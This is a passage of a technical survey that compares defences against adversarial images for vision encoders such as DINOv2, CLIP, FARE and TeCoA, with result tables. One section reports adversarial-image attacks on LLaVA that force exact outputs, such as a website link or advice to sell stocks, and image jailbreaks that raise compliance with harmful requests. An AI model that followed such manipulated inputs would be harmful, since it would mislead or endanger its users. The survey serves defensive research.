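Without a defence, DINOv2 fails under either attack. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) compared several attack objectives on its smallest version, keeping overall image distortion about equal. The scores are percentages on PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs.

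| What the attack targets | Classification accuracy | Segmentation overlap |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Class token | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Patch embeddings | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| Classification loss | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Segmentation loss | 40.6 | 9.2 |

Each output-space attack did the most damage to its own task, but the attack on the segmentation loss left classification accuracy at 40.6%. Attacking the patch embeddings came within 2.4 points of the best attack on each task. It also did more damage than attacking the class token, even to classification. Kowalczuk and colleagues attacked only the class token in their classification tests, so the hardened DINO's 73% may overstate its resistance to embedding-space attacks.

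Robustness on one task can also be a poor guide to robustness on another in encoders that haven't been hardened. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) compared seven self-supervised encoders with a supervised one, averaging results over several attacks. On ImageNet classification, the best self-supervised encoder had 40.5% accuracy under attack and the supervised one had 34.5%. In segmentation, every encoder lost about three-quarters or more of its score. They conclude that self-supervised encoders are consistently more robust on ImageNet, but three of the seven, including DINO, had slightly lower accuracy under attack than the supervised encoder.

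### Defences tested against both attacks

Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, hardened DINOv2 without changing its weights. A transformer receives an image as a sequence of vectors, one per patch. They added ten more vectors, r, the same for every image, and trained only these to maximise

cos(f([r, x]), f(x)) + cos(f([r, x′]), f(x))

The first term preserves the embeddings of unaltered images, and the second pulls each attacked embedding back to the original. Training needed only about 200 updates, and accuracy on unaltered images fell by 0.5 points on average.

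The table gives results for two sizes of DINOv2 before and after adding the vectors. It lists the similarity between original and attacked embeddings under an embedding-space attack, and ImageNet accuracy under an output-space attack.

| Encoder | Similarity before | Similarity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Large | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.3% | 62.9% |

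The small encoder's embeddings stayed closer to the originals, but it kept only about half as many correct labels. High average similarity under one attack is therefore weak evidence of accuracy under the other.

These figures look far better than DeACL's on DINO, but the attacks were much weaker in one respect. The attacker computed them on the public DINOv2, without the extra vectors, which the defender keeps secret. Almost any large change to an encoder can disrupt such attacks. In the study of task-agnostic attacks, Pulfer and colleagues retrained all of DINOv2's weights for ImageNet classification, with no adversarial training. This raised accuracy on ten easy categories from 0.2% to 92.4% under an embedding-space attack made on the public version. *Robustness Tokens* acknowledges that an attacker might train similar vectors to build a stronger attack. Until someone tries this, the results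 show resistance to attacks made on the public encoder, not to white-box attacks on the defended one.

Another approach is to clean the image before it reaches the encoder. *Beyond Classification* (2025) found that removing perturbations with a strong diffusion-based denoiser harmed DINOv2's performance on every task and at every model size. *Dithering Defense* uses a method that needs less compute. It reduces each colour channel to a few levels, passes each pixel's rounding error to its neighbours, and blurs the result.

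With three levels and a budget of 3/255, the defence raised DINOv2's classification accuracy under output-space PGD from 0% to 89.0%. In image retrieval, where the attack targets the embedding, it raised average precision from 0.5% to 75.7%. On unaltered images, it lowered classification accuracy from 94.9% to 90.8% and retrieval precision from 84.5% to 77.1%. Classification accuracy was 79.6% under a stronger attack designed to survive changes to the image.

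An attacker who knew about the defence lowered accuracy only to 77.3%, but the attack may have been weak. It approximated the reduction in colour levels, and its description does not mention the blur. When the attacker always used the same three levels as the defence, accuracy was 89.9%, higher than against an attacker who knew nothing about the defence. Knowing more should not make an attack worse, so the search was probably following poor gradients, as in the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke. An attack through the complete defence, including the blur, could lower accuracy much further.

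Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest training on embedding-space attacks and then on output-space attacks for each intended task. Zhang and colleagues had already tried something close to this on CIFAR-10, starting from the DeACL encoder and adversarially training the whole classifier with labels. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.39%, compared with 45.31% for DeACL with a frozen encoder and 46.19% for supervised adversarial training alone. The two kinds of training therefore seem to complement each other, at least for a small network on matched data. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well the final encoder resisted embedding-space attacks. The supervised step also adapts the encoder to a single task, so a developer who wants one encoder for classification, segmentation and depth would have to find a way to train against attacks on all three.

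## CLIP encoders hardened with labels or with embeddings alone

CLIP can use a list of written descriptions as its head, so it doesn't need a separately trained head for every task, as the DINO benchmark did. Developers can harden CLIP's image encoder with output-space attacks on the classifier those descriptions form, or with embedding-space attacks that don't use the descriptions. Researchers have compared the two methods on the same encoder, photographs and budgets. Embedding-space hardening protected CLIP's predictions far better than it protected DINO's.

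### Sentences as a head

OpenAI trained CLIP's image and text encoders together on 400 million captioned pictures, so pictures and text share one embedding space. To build a dog-breed classifier, a user writes "a photo of a golden retriever", "a photo of a Labrador" and so on, and embeds each description. The classifier picks the description whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's.

Let u_k be the text embedding for category k, scaled to length 1. The category's score is

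cos(f(x), u_k) = f(x) · u_k / ‖f(x)‖₂

CLIP's zero-shot classifier is a linear head applied to an image embedding of length 1. Its weight vectors are the embeddings of sentences that name the categories. Researchers call it zero-shot because changing the sentences gives a new classifier without any training. This design also helps an output-space attacker, because the text encoder is public and anyone who can guess the category names can rebuild the head.

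An attacker may also be able to alter the text. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) harden the text encoder against this in *Robustness in Both Domains*. The comparisons of image encoders below mostly keep the text fixed.

### TeCoA and FARE

TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues proposed in 2023, is ordinary adversarial training applied to this classifier. For a photograph with correct label y, the attacker looks for the permitted x′ that maximises

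−log [ e^(cos(f(x′), u_y)/τ) / Σ_k e^(cos(f(x′), u_k)/τ) ]

and the developer adjusts the image encoder to lower the result. The constant τ comes from CLIP's original training. The sum covers ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and their text embeddings stay fixed.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, object that this loss ignores every description outside ImageNet's list, so training can distort an image's similarity to all the others. Because the loss uses cosine similarity, training can also stretch or shrink embeddings freely, which may harm systems that use the unscaled embedding. Their alternative, FARE, needs neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, f₀, and minimises

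max over permitted x′ of ‖f(x′) − f₀(x)‖₂²

Unlike DeACL, FARE needs only one loss term, because the unaltered image x is itself a permitted x′. If the loss reached zero, f(x) would also equal f₀(x).

Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, ran both attacks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the results in CLIP's embedding space. TeCoA's attack, which uses the label text, cut the average similarity to the correct label from 0.29 to 0.12 and left a similarity of 0.60 to the original photograph. FARE's attack, which doesn't use the text, moved the embedding much further from the original, to a similarity of 0.27, but reduced the similarity to the label less, to 0.17.

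### How embedding distance limits text similarity

Schlarmann and colleagues proved that an encoder that stays close to the original also preserves CLIP's comparisons with text. For any description with embedding u,

|cos(f(x), u) − cos(f₀(x), u)| ≤ 2‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖₂ / max(‖f(x)‖₂, ‖f₀(x)‖₂)

The bound is stated for one photograph and two encoders, but its proof works for any two image embeddings. So f(x′) can replace f(x), and the bound also covers attacks.

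Suppose the original embedding has length 10 and the hardened encoder's embedding under attack is 0.5 away from it. If the attacked embedding is at most as long as the original, its similarity to any description differs from the original similarity by at most 0.1. The correct description might lose 0.1 while another gains 0.1, so the bound guarantees that the label stays the same only if the correct description led by more than 0.2. The average similarity to the correct label is 0.29, so leads that large are probably rare. The theorem explains why FARE's protection need not depend on a particular list of categories, but it certifies few labels unless the distance is very small.

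Schlarmann and colleagues also attacked the embeddings of 500 ImageNet photographs at a budget of 4/255, the same budget used to train both hardened encoders. The table gives the average squared distance from the original CLIP embedding.

| Encoder | Unaltered photographs | Attacked photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE | 47.6 | 81.9 |

Most of the large distance between TeCoA's embeddings and CLIP's was there before the attack. The attack added 42 to TeCoA's distance and 34 to FARE's. Output-space training therefore seems to have stabilised the embedding considerably, as it did in the bird-sound study, without penalising its movement. The evidence is indirect, because the attack pushed embeddings away from CLIP's original embedding, not from each encoder's own embedding of the clean image.

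### Accuracy on ImageNet and elsewhere

For the main comparison, Schlarmann and colleagues hardened ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP, with each method. They trained both versions for two passes over the same ImageNet photographs, with ten PGD steps per attack. They then tested both with two output-space attacks from AutoAttack, on ImageNet and on 13 datasets not used for hardening.

| Method | Training budget | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Others, no attack | Others, 2/255 | Others, 4/255 |
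|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.2% | 62.3% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.2% | 46.1% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 75.2% | 60.6% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 70.4% | 52.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

TeCoA is 8 to 21 points more robust than FARE on ImageNet. On the other datasets, FARE is about seven points more accurate without an attack, but under attack neither method is consistently better. With the smaller training budget, FARE is 6.5 points behind TeCoA at 4/255.

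FARE does best against TeCoA when both are trained at 4/255 and attacked at 2/255, where it leads by 3.6 points. Much of that lead comes from FARE's higher clean accuracy, since TeCoA keeps 78% of its clean accuracy under attack and FARE keeps 75%. FARE's half-point lead at 4/255 comes almost entirely from PCAM, a set of tissue images with two categories. FARE scores 50.2% there, no better than guessing, and TeCoA scores 44.0%.

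Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, retrained a smaller CLIP with each method under the same conditions and found the same pattern. At 4/255, TeCoA had 28.6% accuracy on ImageNet and FARE had 19.1%. On 13 other datasets, TeCoA had 23.0% and FARE had 23.5%.

The newer *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) appears to contradict this, reporting ImageNet accuracy at 2/255 of 23.3% for TeCoA and 23.8% for FARE. But the training recipe can matter as much as the choice between TeCoA and FARE. Each method in that comparison uses its own published recipe, and TeCoA's was weak. When Schlarmann and colleagues retrained TeCoA with their own settings at 1/255, its ImageNet accuracy under attack rose from 35.8% to 53.2%, while its average on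 other datasets stayed at 38.2%.

### Is it the attack or the labels?

TeCoA and FARE use different attacks, but TeCoA also learns from ImageNet's labels, and FARE keeps the encoder close to its original state. Either of these last two differences could produce the pattern in the table.

TeCoA certainly learns the ImageNet labels. At the smaller budget, it raised accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs from 74.9% to 80.2%, while accuracy on other datasets fell by 13 points. Nguyen and colleagues found further evidence when they trained one encoder with each loss, penalised differences between the two, and averaged their weights into a third. At 4/255, their encoder with TeCoA's loss was more robust than the published TeCoA encoder on ImageNet (49.4% against 44.3%) but less robust on other datasets (28.4% against 31.9%).

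Waseda and colleagues ran a more direct test in July 2025. Their method, QT-AFT, adds a text term to FARE's loss. A captioning model first describes each ImageNet photograph in about 50 words. The attack then moves the embedding away from both the original embedding and the caption, by maximising

‖f(x′) − f₀(x)‖₂² + λ · (loss on matching x′ to its own caption)

with λ = 10. The matching loss has the same form as TeCoA's, with the captions of the other photographs in the batch as the wrong answers. Training minimises the same sum. Waseda and colleagues also tried a version with category labels in place of captions. The table gives accuracy for a mid-sized CLIP, ViT-B/16, under AutoAttack at 4/255.

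| Training | ImageNet | 16 other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 32.8% | 21.8% |
| FARE | 20.0% | 22.4% |
| FARE with labels | 26.9% | 23.3% |
| FARE with captions (QT-AFT) | 19.6% | 25.8% |

Training with labels helped mostly on ImageNet, while training with captions helped only on other datasets, although both versions attack the match between image and text. This suggests that TeCoA's specialisation comes from the text rather than the kind of attack. As a further hint, removing the nouns from the captions lowered average accuracy from 25.8% to 23.2% but raised accuracy on a texture dataset, whose categories are adjectives, from 14.6% to 20.8%.

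On ViT-L/14, QT-AFT averaged 24.7% over 12 datasets, below FARE's 25.5% and TeCoA's 25.0%. This is again because of PCAM, without which QT-AFT leads FARE by about 0.8 points.

Overfitting to ImageNet's labels does not fully explain FARE's advantage over TeCoA. When Cui and colleagues also trained both methods on captioned web pictures instead of ImageNet, FARE averaged 30.1% accuracy under attack across 16 classification datasets, and TeCoA averaged 25.9%. With CoCa, another image-and-text model, the averages were 44.1% and 29.9%. TeCoA had no ImageNet labels to overfit to in these runs, so FARE's link to the original encoder probably helps too.

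That link can act on predictions instead of embeddings. Let Δ be the difference between the attacked embedding and the original one, with both scaled to length 1. FARE's penalty, in this scaled form, is ‖Δ‖₂², which treats every direction alike. Cui and colleagues show that a penalty on changes in CLIP's original probabilities p is approximately

(1/4τ²) · Σ_i Σ_j p_i p_j ((u_i − u_j) · Δ)²

when Δ is small. It acts only along differences between descriptions, and mainly between descriptions that CLIP already finds plausible. In one training pipeline, the embedding penalty gave 58.7% accuracy without an attack and 34.4% with one. The prediction penalty gave 54.8% and 34.9%. Robustness was almost the same, but the embedding penalty preserved more of the encoder's ordinary accuracy.

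*Double Visual Defense* (2025) describes a version of CLIP trained from scratch against attacks that disrupt image-caption matching. It reports much better robustness with CLIP's zero-shot ability intact, which supports the idea that training against output-space attacks can work well when the text is broader than class labels.

### Inside a vision-language model

LLaVA passes embeddings from a frozen CLIP encoder to a language model. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced that encoder with each hardened version without retraining the rest of LLaVA. Good results were not guaranteed, because FARE's loss covers only the class token, whereas LLaVA uses all the tokens from the encoder's second-to-last layer.

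The untargeted attacks have full access to LLaVA and raise its loss on correct captions or answers. The table covers encoders hardened at 4/255. CIDEr measures a caption's overlap with human captions and can exceed 100. VQAv2 is a set of questions about photographs.

| Encoder | COCO CIDEr, no attack | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2 accuracy, no attack | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
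| CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 41.0% | 31.7% |
| FARE | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |

FARE leads to better captions than training with labels at every perturbation budget, but it leads to better answers to questions only when there is no attack. The results for OpenFlamingo, another model with a frozen CLIP encoder, are similar, but the differences are smaller.

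These scores depend heavily on the attack. On a sample of COCO images, an earlier attack at 2/255 lowered the CIDEr score of OpenFlamingo with FARE to 67.9. The new attack, which saves its most compute-intensive steps for images that lighter steps failed to break, lowered it to 30.4.

Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output one of six exact sentences, such as a link to a website or advice to sell stocks. They used 25 images per sentence and 10,000 attack steps. The attack succeeded every time on the original encoder, even at 2/255, and never on encoders hardened at 4/255 with TeCoA or FARE. When they attacked encoders hardened at 2/255 with a 4/255 perturbation, it succeeded 5 times in 150 on TeCoA and 3 times in 150 on FARE, too few to rank the two methods.

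It is much easier to stop an attacker from making a model output an exact sentence than to keep the model's captions correct under attack. With perturbations of up to 4/255, every targeted attack on FARE failed, but the untargeted attack cut its caption score by more than half.

Hardening also helped against jailbreaks, which use an altered image to make a model comply with harmful requests. At 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 of 40 requests with the original encoder, 14 with TeCoA and 15 with FARE. Without an attack, it complied with 12, 14 and 13, respectively. At 64/255, compliance rose to 36 with the original encoder and 23 with either hardened one. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary because jailbreak attacks keep improving.

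Cui and colleagues' October 2026 comparison shows how much the head matters. It includes AGFT, which replaces the labels in adversarial training with softened predictions from the original CLIP, and introduces TRAG, which adds a penalty on movement away from the original embedding to TeCoA's loss. The penalty is strongest in the directions a text's embedding would move if its word vectors changed slightly. The table uses ViT-L/14 encoders and a budget of 2/255.

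| Method | Classification, no attack | Classification, attacked | LLaVA CIDEr, no attack | LLaVA CIDEr, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 64.1% | 40.0% | 101.9 | 40.4 |
| FARE | 69.1% | 45.0% | 115.7 | 70.1 |
| QT-AFT | 69.1% | 45.4% | 117.9 | 71.3 |
| AGFT | 67.4% | 46.8% | 102.9 | 38.4 |
| TRAG | 70.8% | 49.5% | 116.2 | 73.5 |

AGFT beats FARE at classification under attack, but inside LLaVA its score is only slightly more than half of FARE's, probably because LLaVA's language model was trained on the original CLIP's embeddings. The three methods that penalise distance from those embeddings all score above 70.

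Staying close to the original embedding matters less for classification alone. On a smaller CLIP, with embeddings scaled to length 1, FARE's embeddings of attacked images had an average squared distance of 0.19 from the originals, and FARE kept 39.7% of the original encoder's correct labels under attack. AGFT had a larger average squared distance, 0.61, but kept 45.0% of the labels. Almost all of that distance came from training, since it was already 0.60 on unaltered images.

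Hardened encoders still tend to perform worse in ordinary use. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested classification, segmentation and question answering on naturally difficult images, and found that robust versions of CLIP did worse than the original in most cases.

### Ignoring function words

*Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Tian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes an addition to both kinds of hardening. The researchers found that removing function words such as "the" and "on" from the text made attacks on image-text matching succeed less often. Their method computes how strongly these words connect to each part of the image and subtracts that from the model's attention.

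The function-word method needs layers that combine text and image, which CLIP lacks, so Tian and colleagues retrained other models, including ALBEF and BLIP, with TeCoA or FARE and added the method to them. The gains against untargeted attacks were small. For BLIP at 4/255, adding it lowered the success rate of APGD from 75.4% to 72.2% with TeCoA and from 78.7% to 76.1% with FARE. On ALBEF the changes were mostly under one percentage point.

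The method looks much stronger when used alone against targeted attacks, but this is partly because the test was weak. When the attacker searched for images matching a chosen text on BLIP at 4/255, ordinary APGD succeeded 28.4% of the time. A version that masked the function words while computing the attack succeeded 60.6% of the time, so ordinary APGD had missed many images that fool the model.

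### Attacks that carry over among hardened encoders

An attacker may not know which hardened encoder a system uses. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, images made against the original CLIP did almost no harm to models with TeCoA or FARE encoders. But an attacker can download a hardened encoder and make the images against that instead.

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested this on four versions of LLaVA that differed only in the image encoder. They took 500 questions that every version answered correctly and used PGD at 4/255 to attack LLaVA's answer. SimCLIP is another label-free hardening method. The table shows how often the altered images produced a wrong answer.

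| Images made on | CLIP | FARE | TeCoA | SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 2.2% | 13.8% | 7.0% | 11.6% |
| TeCoA | 0.8% | 6.4% | 13.8% | 6.2% |
| SimCLIP | 2.4% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 12.8% |

Adversarial images made against FARE fool SimCLIP almost as often as images made against SimCLIP itself. They fool TeCoA about half as often as images made against TeCoA, so training with labels instead of embeddings reduces how often the attacks transfer but does not prevent it. Wang and colleagues argue that hardening leaves encoders sensitive to the same parts of an image. The three encoders may also resemble each other because they all started from CLIP.

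The rates are low partly because the attack is weak. It fooled the undefended model only 35% of the time, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues' attack left that model with no correct answers on VQAv2 at the same budget. A stronger attack on a public hardened encoder might transfer more often.

### Why CLIP fared better than DINO

DeACL and FARE both trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, and both faced output-space attacks on other datasets. Their results are nevertheless very different.

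| Encoder and method | Training budget | Attack budget | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO with DeACL | 4/255 | 8/255 | 2% | 23% |
| CLIP with FARE | 2/255 | 4/255 | 25.9% | 61.7% |
| CLIP with FARE | 4/255 | 4/255 | 34.6% | 74.4% |

The mismatch between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 cannot explain the gap by itself, because it applied to FARE too. The encoder's size cannot explain it either, because Nguyen and colleagues' smaller CLIP kept 30.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with FARE at 4/255.

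The attack budget probably explains part of this, since it was twice the training budget in the DINO benchmark. FARE also loses a lot of accuracy when attacked at twice its training budget, though it stays well above chance on CIFAR-10. But the 8/255 attack is larger in absolute terms, and FARE's protection also fails at large enough budgets. A small CLIP hardened at 1/255 kept only 2.9% average accuracy at 4/255.

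The head may also matter. A trained linear head, as in the DINO benchmark, can rely on any direction that separates the categories, including directions in which an attack easily moves the embedding. CLIP's text embeddings were fixed before the hardening, so they did not adapt to the new encoder. The DINO training may also be flawed, because it may have used attacks on the original encoder, whereas FARE attacks the encoder as it changes.

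Training linear heads on FARE's encoder and attacking them at both 4/255 and 8/255 would separate the effect of the head from the effect of the perturbation budget.

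## Untargeted and targeted robustness of an embedding

DeACL and FARE train encoders only against attacks that push an embedding away from its usual position, which leaves open how well the encoders resist attacks that steer the embedding to a chosen target.

An embedding that is robust to untargeted attacks is also robust to targeted ones, at least when the target is far away. Suppose no permitted change to a photograph moves its embedding by more than r, and the target is a distance D away. By the triangle inequality, the attacked embedding is still at least D − r from the target. If D is 10 and r is 2, at least 80% of the distance remains. The reverse does not hold, because an embedding may move a long way without approaching any target.

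Even the first implication can fail if a system accepts approximate matches. Suppose a face-verification system matches any two photographs whose embeddings are less than 1 apart, and the attacker's embedding is 1.5 from the victim's. Moving it 0.6 towards the victim's leaves a distance of 0.9, so the photograph now matches the victim, but it still matches the attacker because it has moved less than 1. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, found that most images that impersonated a victim on an unseen model still matched the attacker. A face-matching system could therefore withstand dodging and still fail to stop impersonation. A classifier cannot fail this way because it gives each image only one label.

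### Measures that need no labels

Petrov and Kwiatkowska measure robustness to untargeted attacks with the universal quantile, the score described earlier, for which lower is better. For targeted attacks, they use the relative quantile, which is the share of distance left, and higher is better.

A movement of a given length matters more where many images have similar embeddings. Two further measures take this into account. Let x̂ be the image x after the untargeted attack that moves its embedding furthest, and let x′ be another random image. The breakaway risk is the probability that the attacked image is closer to the other image than to its own original:

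P[ d(f(x̂), f(x′)) < d(f(x̂), f(x)) ]

The overlap risk comes from attacking two images towards each other. Write x→x′ for the image x altered to resemble x′. The overlap risk is

P[ d(f(x), f(x′→x)) < d(f(x), f(x→x′)) ]

Suppose a cat's embedding is at 0 on a line and a dog's is at 10. If an attack can move each by 3 toward the other, the altered cat is at 3 and the altered dog at 7, so the altered cat is still closer to the original cat. If it can move each by 6, the altered cat is at 6 and the altered dog at 4, so the altered dog is now closer to the original cat.

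Nobody can compute the worst-case attacks in these definitions exactly, so Petrov and Kwiatkowska estimate both risks with PGD.

### Encoders without adversarial training

The comparison covers six self-supervised encoders and one supervised encoder, all with the ResNet-50 architecture. The first four measures in the table use 1,000 photographs from PASS, an unlabelled dataset of images without people, and a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255). The last column shows how often a targeted attack made a classifier mistake a cat for a dog or the reverse.

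| Encoder | Universal quantile, 5 steps | Breakaway risk | Distance to target left, 50 steps | Overlap risk | Impersonation, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMDIM | 81.3% | 0.414% | 44.3% | 34.3% | 91.0% |
| PixPro | 14.4% | 0.190% | 37.6% | 39.7% | 86.7% |
| SimCLR v2 | 43.7% | 0.039% | 36.4% | 45.6% | 88.6% |
| SimSiam | 72.6% | 0.146% | 28.1% | 40.7% | 80.6% |
| MoCo, non-semantic negatives | 46.8% | 0.211% | 22.2% | 93.5% | 85.6% |
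| MoCo v2 | 65.1% | 0.254% | 20.5% | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| Supervised | 98.7% | 0.120% | 27.4% | 92.5% | 89.9% |

AMDIM was the most robust encoder to targeted attacks but among the least robust to untargeted ones. It kept the largest share of the distance to the target and had the lowest overlap risk, but it had the highest breakaway risk and, among the self-supervised encoders, the highest universal quantile. PixPro resisted a short untargeted attack far better than the others, and SimCLR had the lowest breakaway risk. After 50 untargeted steps, every encoder reached 99.9%, so the first column shows only how quickly the attack works.

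The breakaway risks, measured after 25 steps, were at most 0.414%. They look surprisingly low because by 30 steps the attack typically moved embeddings further than 99.9% of random pairs are apart. The risks are probably low because the attack pushes an embedding away from all photographs at once. For example, if another photograph's embedding is 3 from the original, and the attack moves the original by 10 at right angles to that direction, the attacked embedding ends up √(3² + 10²), or about 10.4, from the other photograph's embedding but only 10 from the original.

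An image search can fail even when the breakaway risk is low. SimCLR's risk of 0.039% means that, in a collection of a million photographs, about 390 would be closer to the attacked image than its original is. For every encoder, at most 0.1% of attacked images had their original as their nearest neighbour.

### Distance to a target and impersonation

For the impersonation test, Petrov and Kwiatkowska trained a linear head on each encoder using ImageNet. They paired photographs of cats and dogs that the resulting classifier labelled correctly, then altered each photograph, without using the head, to bring its embedding close to its partner's.

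The impersonation results nearly reverse the ranking by distance. AMDIM kept the most distance from its targets but was the easiest to impersonate on, while MoCo v2 kept the least but was the hardest. Across the six self-supervised encoders, the rank correlation between the share of distance left and impersonation success is 0.89. If the share of distance left were a useful measure of robustness, the correlation should be negative. Six encoders are too few to establish a general rule, and the two tests used different photographs. One likely reason is that the share of distance left does not show where the head's boundary is.

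The attacks also differed in strength. The distance measurements used steps of 0.001, so 50 steps could change a pixel by at most 0.05 from its random starting value. The published examples of impersonation used steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.10, or about 26/255. Steps of 0.001 were too small to exploit that larger budget. When the budget in the distance test doubled from 0.05 to 0.10, MoCo v2's remaining distance rose slightly, from 20.5% to 21.9%, although a perfect search would have done at least as well with the larger budget. The relative quantiles therefore understate how close a determined attacker could get, especially at the larger budget.

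### Training against pushing or steering

Petrov and Kwiatkowska then fine-tuned MoCo v2 for ten more passes through ImageNet, adding attacked images to its usual contrastive training. They made three versions that differ only in the attack. The first attack steers each image's embedding towards that of another image, the second pushes it away from its original position, and the third raises the contrastive loss. Raising that loss moves the embedding away from that of another view of the same image and towards those of other images, so the third attack combines pushing with some steering.

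The table gives the universal quantile and the distance left after 50 steps at a budget of 0.05.

| Attack in training | Clean accuracy | Universal quantile | Distance to target left | Original is nearest neighbour | Impersonation, 3 steps | Impersonation, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 99.9% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 34.2% | 76.4% |
| Targeted | 60.2% | 75.4% | 62.8% | 17.0% | 18.9% | 76.2% |
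| Untargeted | 59.9% | 30.4% | 64.8% | 35.6% | 15.7% | 71.8% |
| Contrastive loss | 57.2% | 3.4% | 71.7% | 64.4% | 15.2% | 71.9% |

Training on untargeted attacks protected slightly better against targeted attacks than training on targeted attacks did. The difference was only two points and comes from one model of each kind, but the model trained on untargeted attacks did better at both budgets and at every number of steps tested. Its advantage was much larger against untargeted attacks. This fits the triangle inequality, since an encoder that limits how far an embedding can move in any direction also limits how far it can move towards a target, while training on targeted attacks may leave other directions unprotected.

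The advantage did not fully carry over to MoCo v3, which uses a transformer. After 50 steps at a budget of 0.05, the distance left was 31.3% with targeted training and 30.6% with untargeted training, compared with 20.3% before. All three kinds of training also made impersonation easier, raising its success rate from 90.2% to about 95% after 50 steps and from 52.4% to at least 75% after ten. Petrov and Kwiatkowska suggest that the learning rate may have been too low. That could explain a small benefit, but not why the classifier became easier to fool.

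Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, also trained only on untargeted attacks. They fine-tuned the encoder of one image tokenizer, UniTok, with a loss like FARE's. An image tokenizer encodes a picture as a sequence of vectors and replaces each with the nearest entry in a fixed list, so that a language model can process the picture much like text. Across three classification datasets, fine-tuning raised average accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 0% to 50.1% and lowered clean accuracy from 84.1% to 77.8%.

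They then altered pictures to move their embeddings towards those of other pictures. With the original tokenizer, the language model described the target picture. For example, it described a panda when given an altered photograph of a train, whereas with the hardened tokenizer it still described the train. These are a few chosen examples rather than a measured success rate, but they agree with the MoCo v2 result.

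### When a successful attack changes the picture

Fine-tuning MoCo v2 roughly halved impersonation after three attack steps but hardly reduced it after 50. Petrov and Kwiatkowska reply that fine-tuning changed how the successful images looked. Perturbations that fooled the ordinary encoders looked like noise, whereas those that fooled the fine-tuned MoCo v2 visibly distorted the image and sometimes resembled parts of the target animal. They argue that a person checking the images could notice this, but they did not test it with people. An automatic system has no such check. The images that fooled the fine-tuned MoCo v3 did not show the same change.

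Certification gives firmer evidence of a benefit. In a test using randomized smoothing on 200 ImageNet photographs, the fine-tuned versions of MoCo v2 had three times the certified accuracy of the original for changes of Euclidean length 0.935, and their average certified radius was 30% to 38% larger.

Output-space training has a similar effect on targeted attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) altered one photograph to try to match the embedding of a second, while limiting the Euclidean length of the change. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the embedding came close to the second photograph's while the altered photograph still looked like the original. In a ResNet-50 with output-space adversarial training, the embedding came close only when the limit was far larger than the one used in training, and the altered photograph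 then looked like the second. Output-space training also made it harder to reach a chosen prototype in the bird-sound study.

An ordinary encoder can therefore give nearly the same embedding to two pictures with nothing visible in common. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, showed this with no limit on how much the image could change. They altered random noise until a network's late-layer activations matched those for a natural photograph. The network recognised the result as easily as the photograph, but people choosing among 16 categories did little better than chance. The images that other networks recognised tended to be the ones people recognised too. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) likewise found that other networks had trouble recognising images matched to an ordinary network's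 late layer. A separate network can thus serve as a rough check on whether an attack has put anything recognisable into a picture.

### Asking an independent judge

*Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (Yang and Zhou, 2026) applies such a check to attacks that steer images towards a written description. Researchers often report the attacked encoder's similarity score as proof of success. The attack optimises that score, so the score rises whether or not any other model can recognise the target.

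Their attack raises an image's similarity to the target description and lowers its similarity to the correct one. A separately trained ResNet-50 classifier then judges the image. For each category a, they compute a margin from the judge's scores s:

m_a = s_a − log( average of e^(s_c) over all other categories c )

The evidence for the target is the change in its margin minus the average change for 16 other categories chosen at random. If an attack raises the target's margin by 3 and the others' by an average of 1, the evidence is 2. The subtraction removes changes that are not specific to the target.

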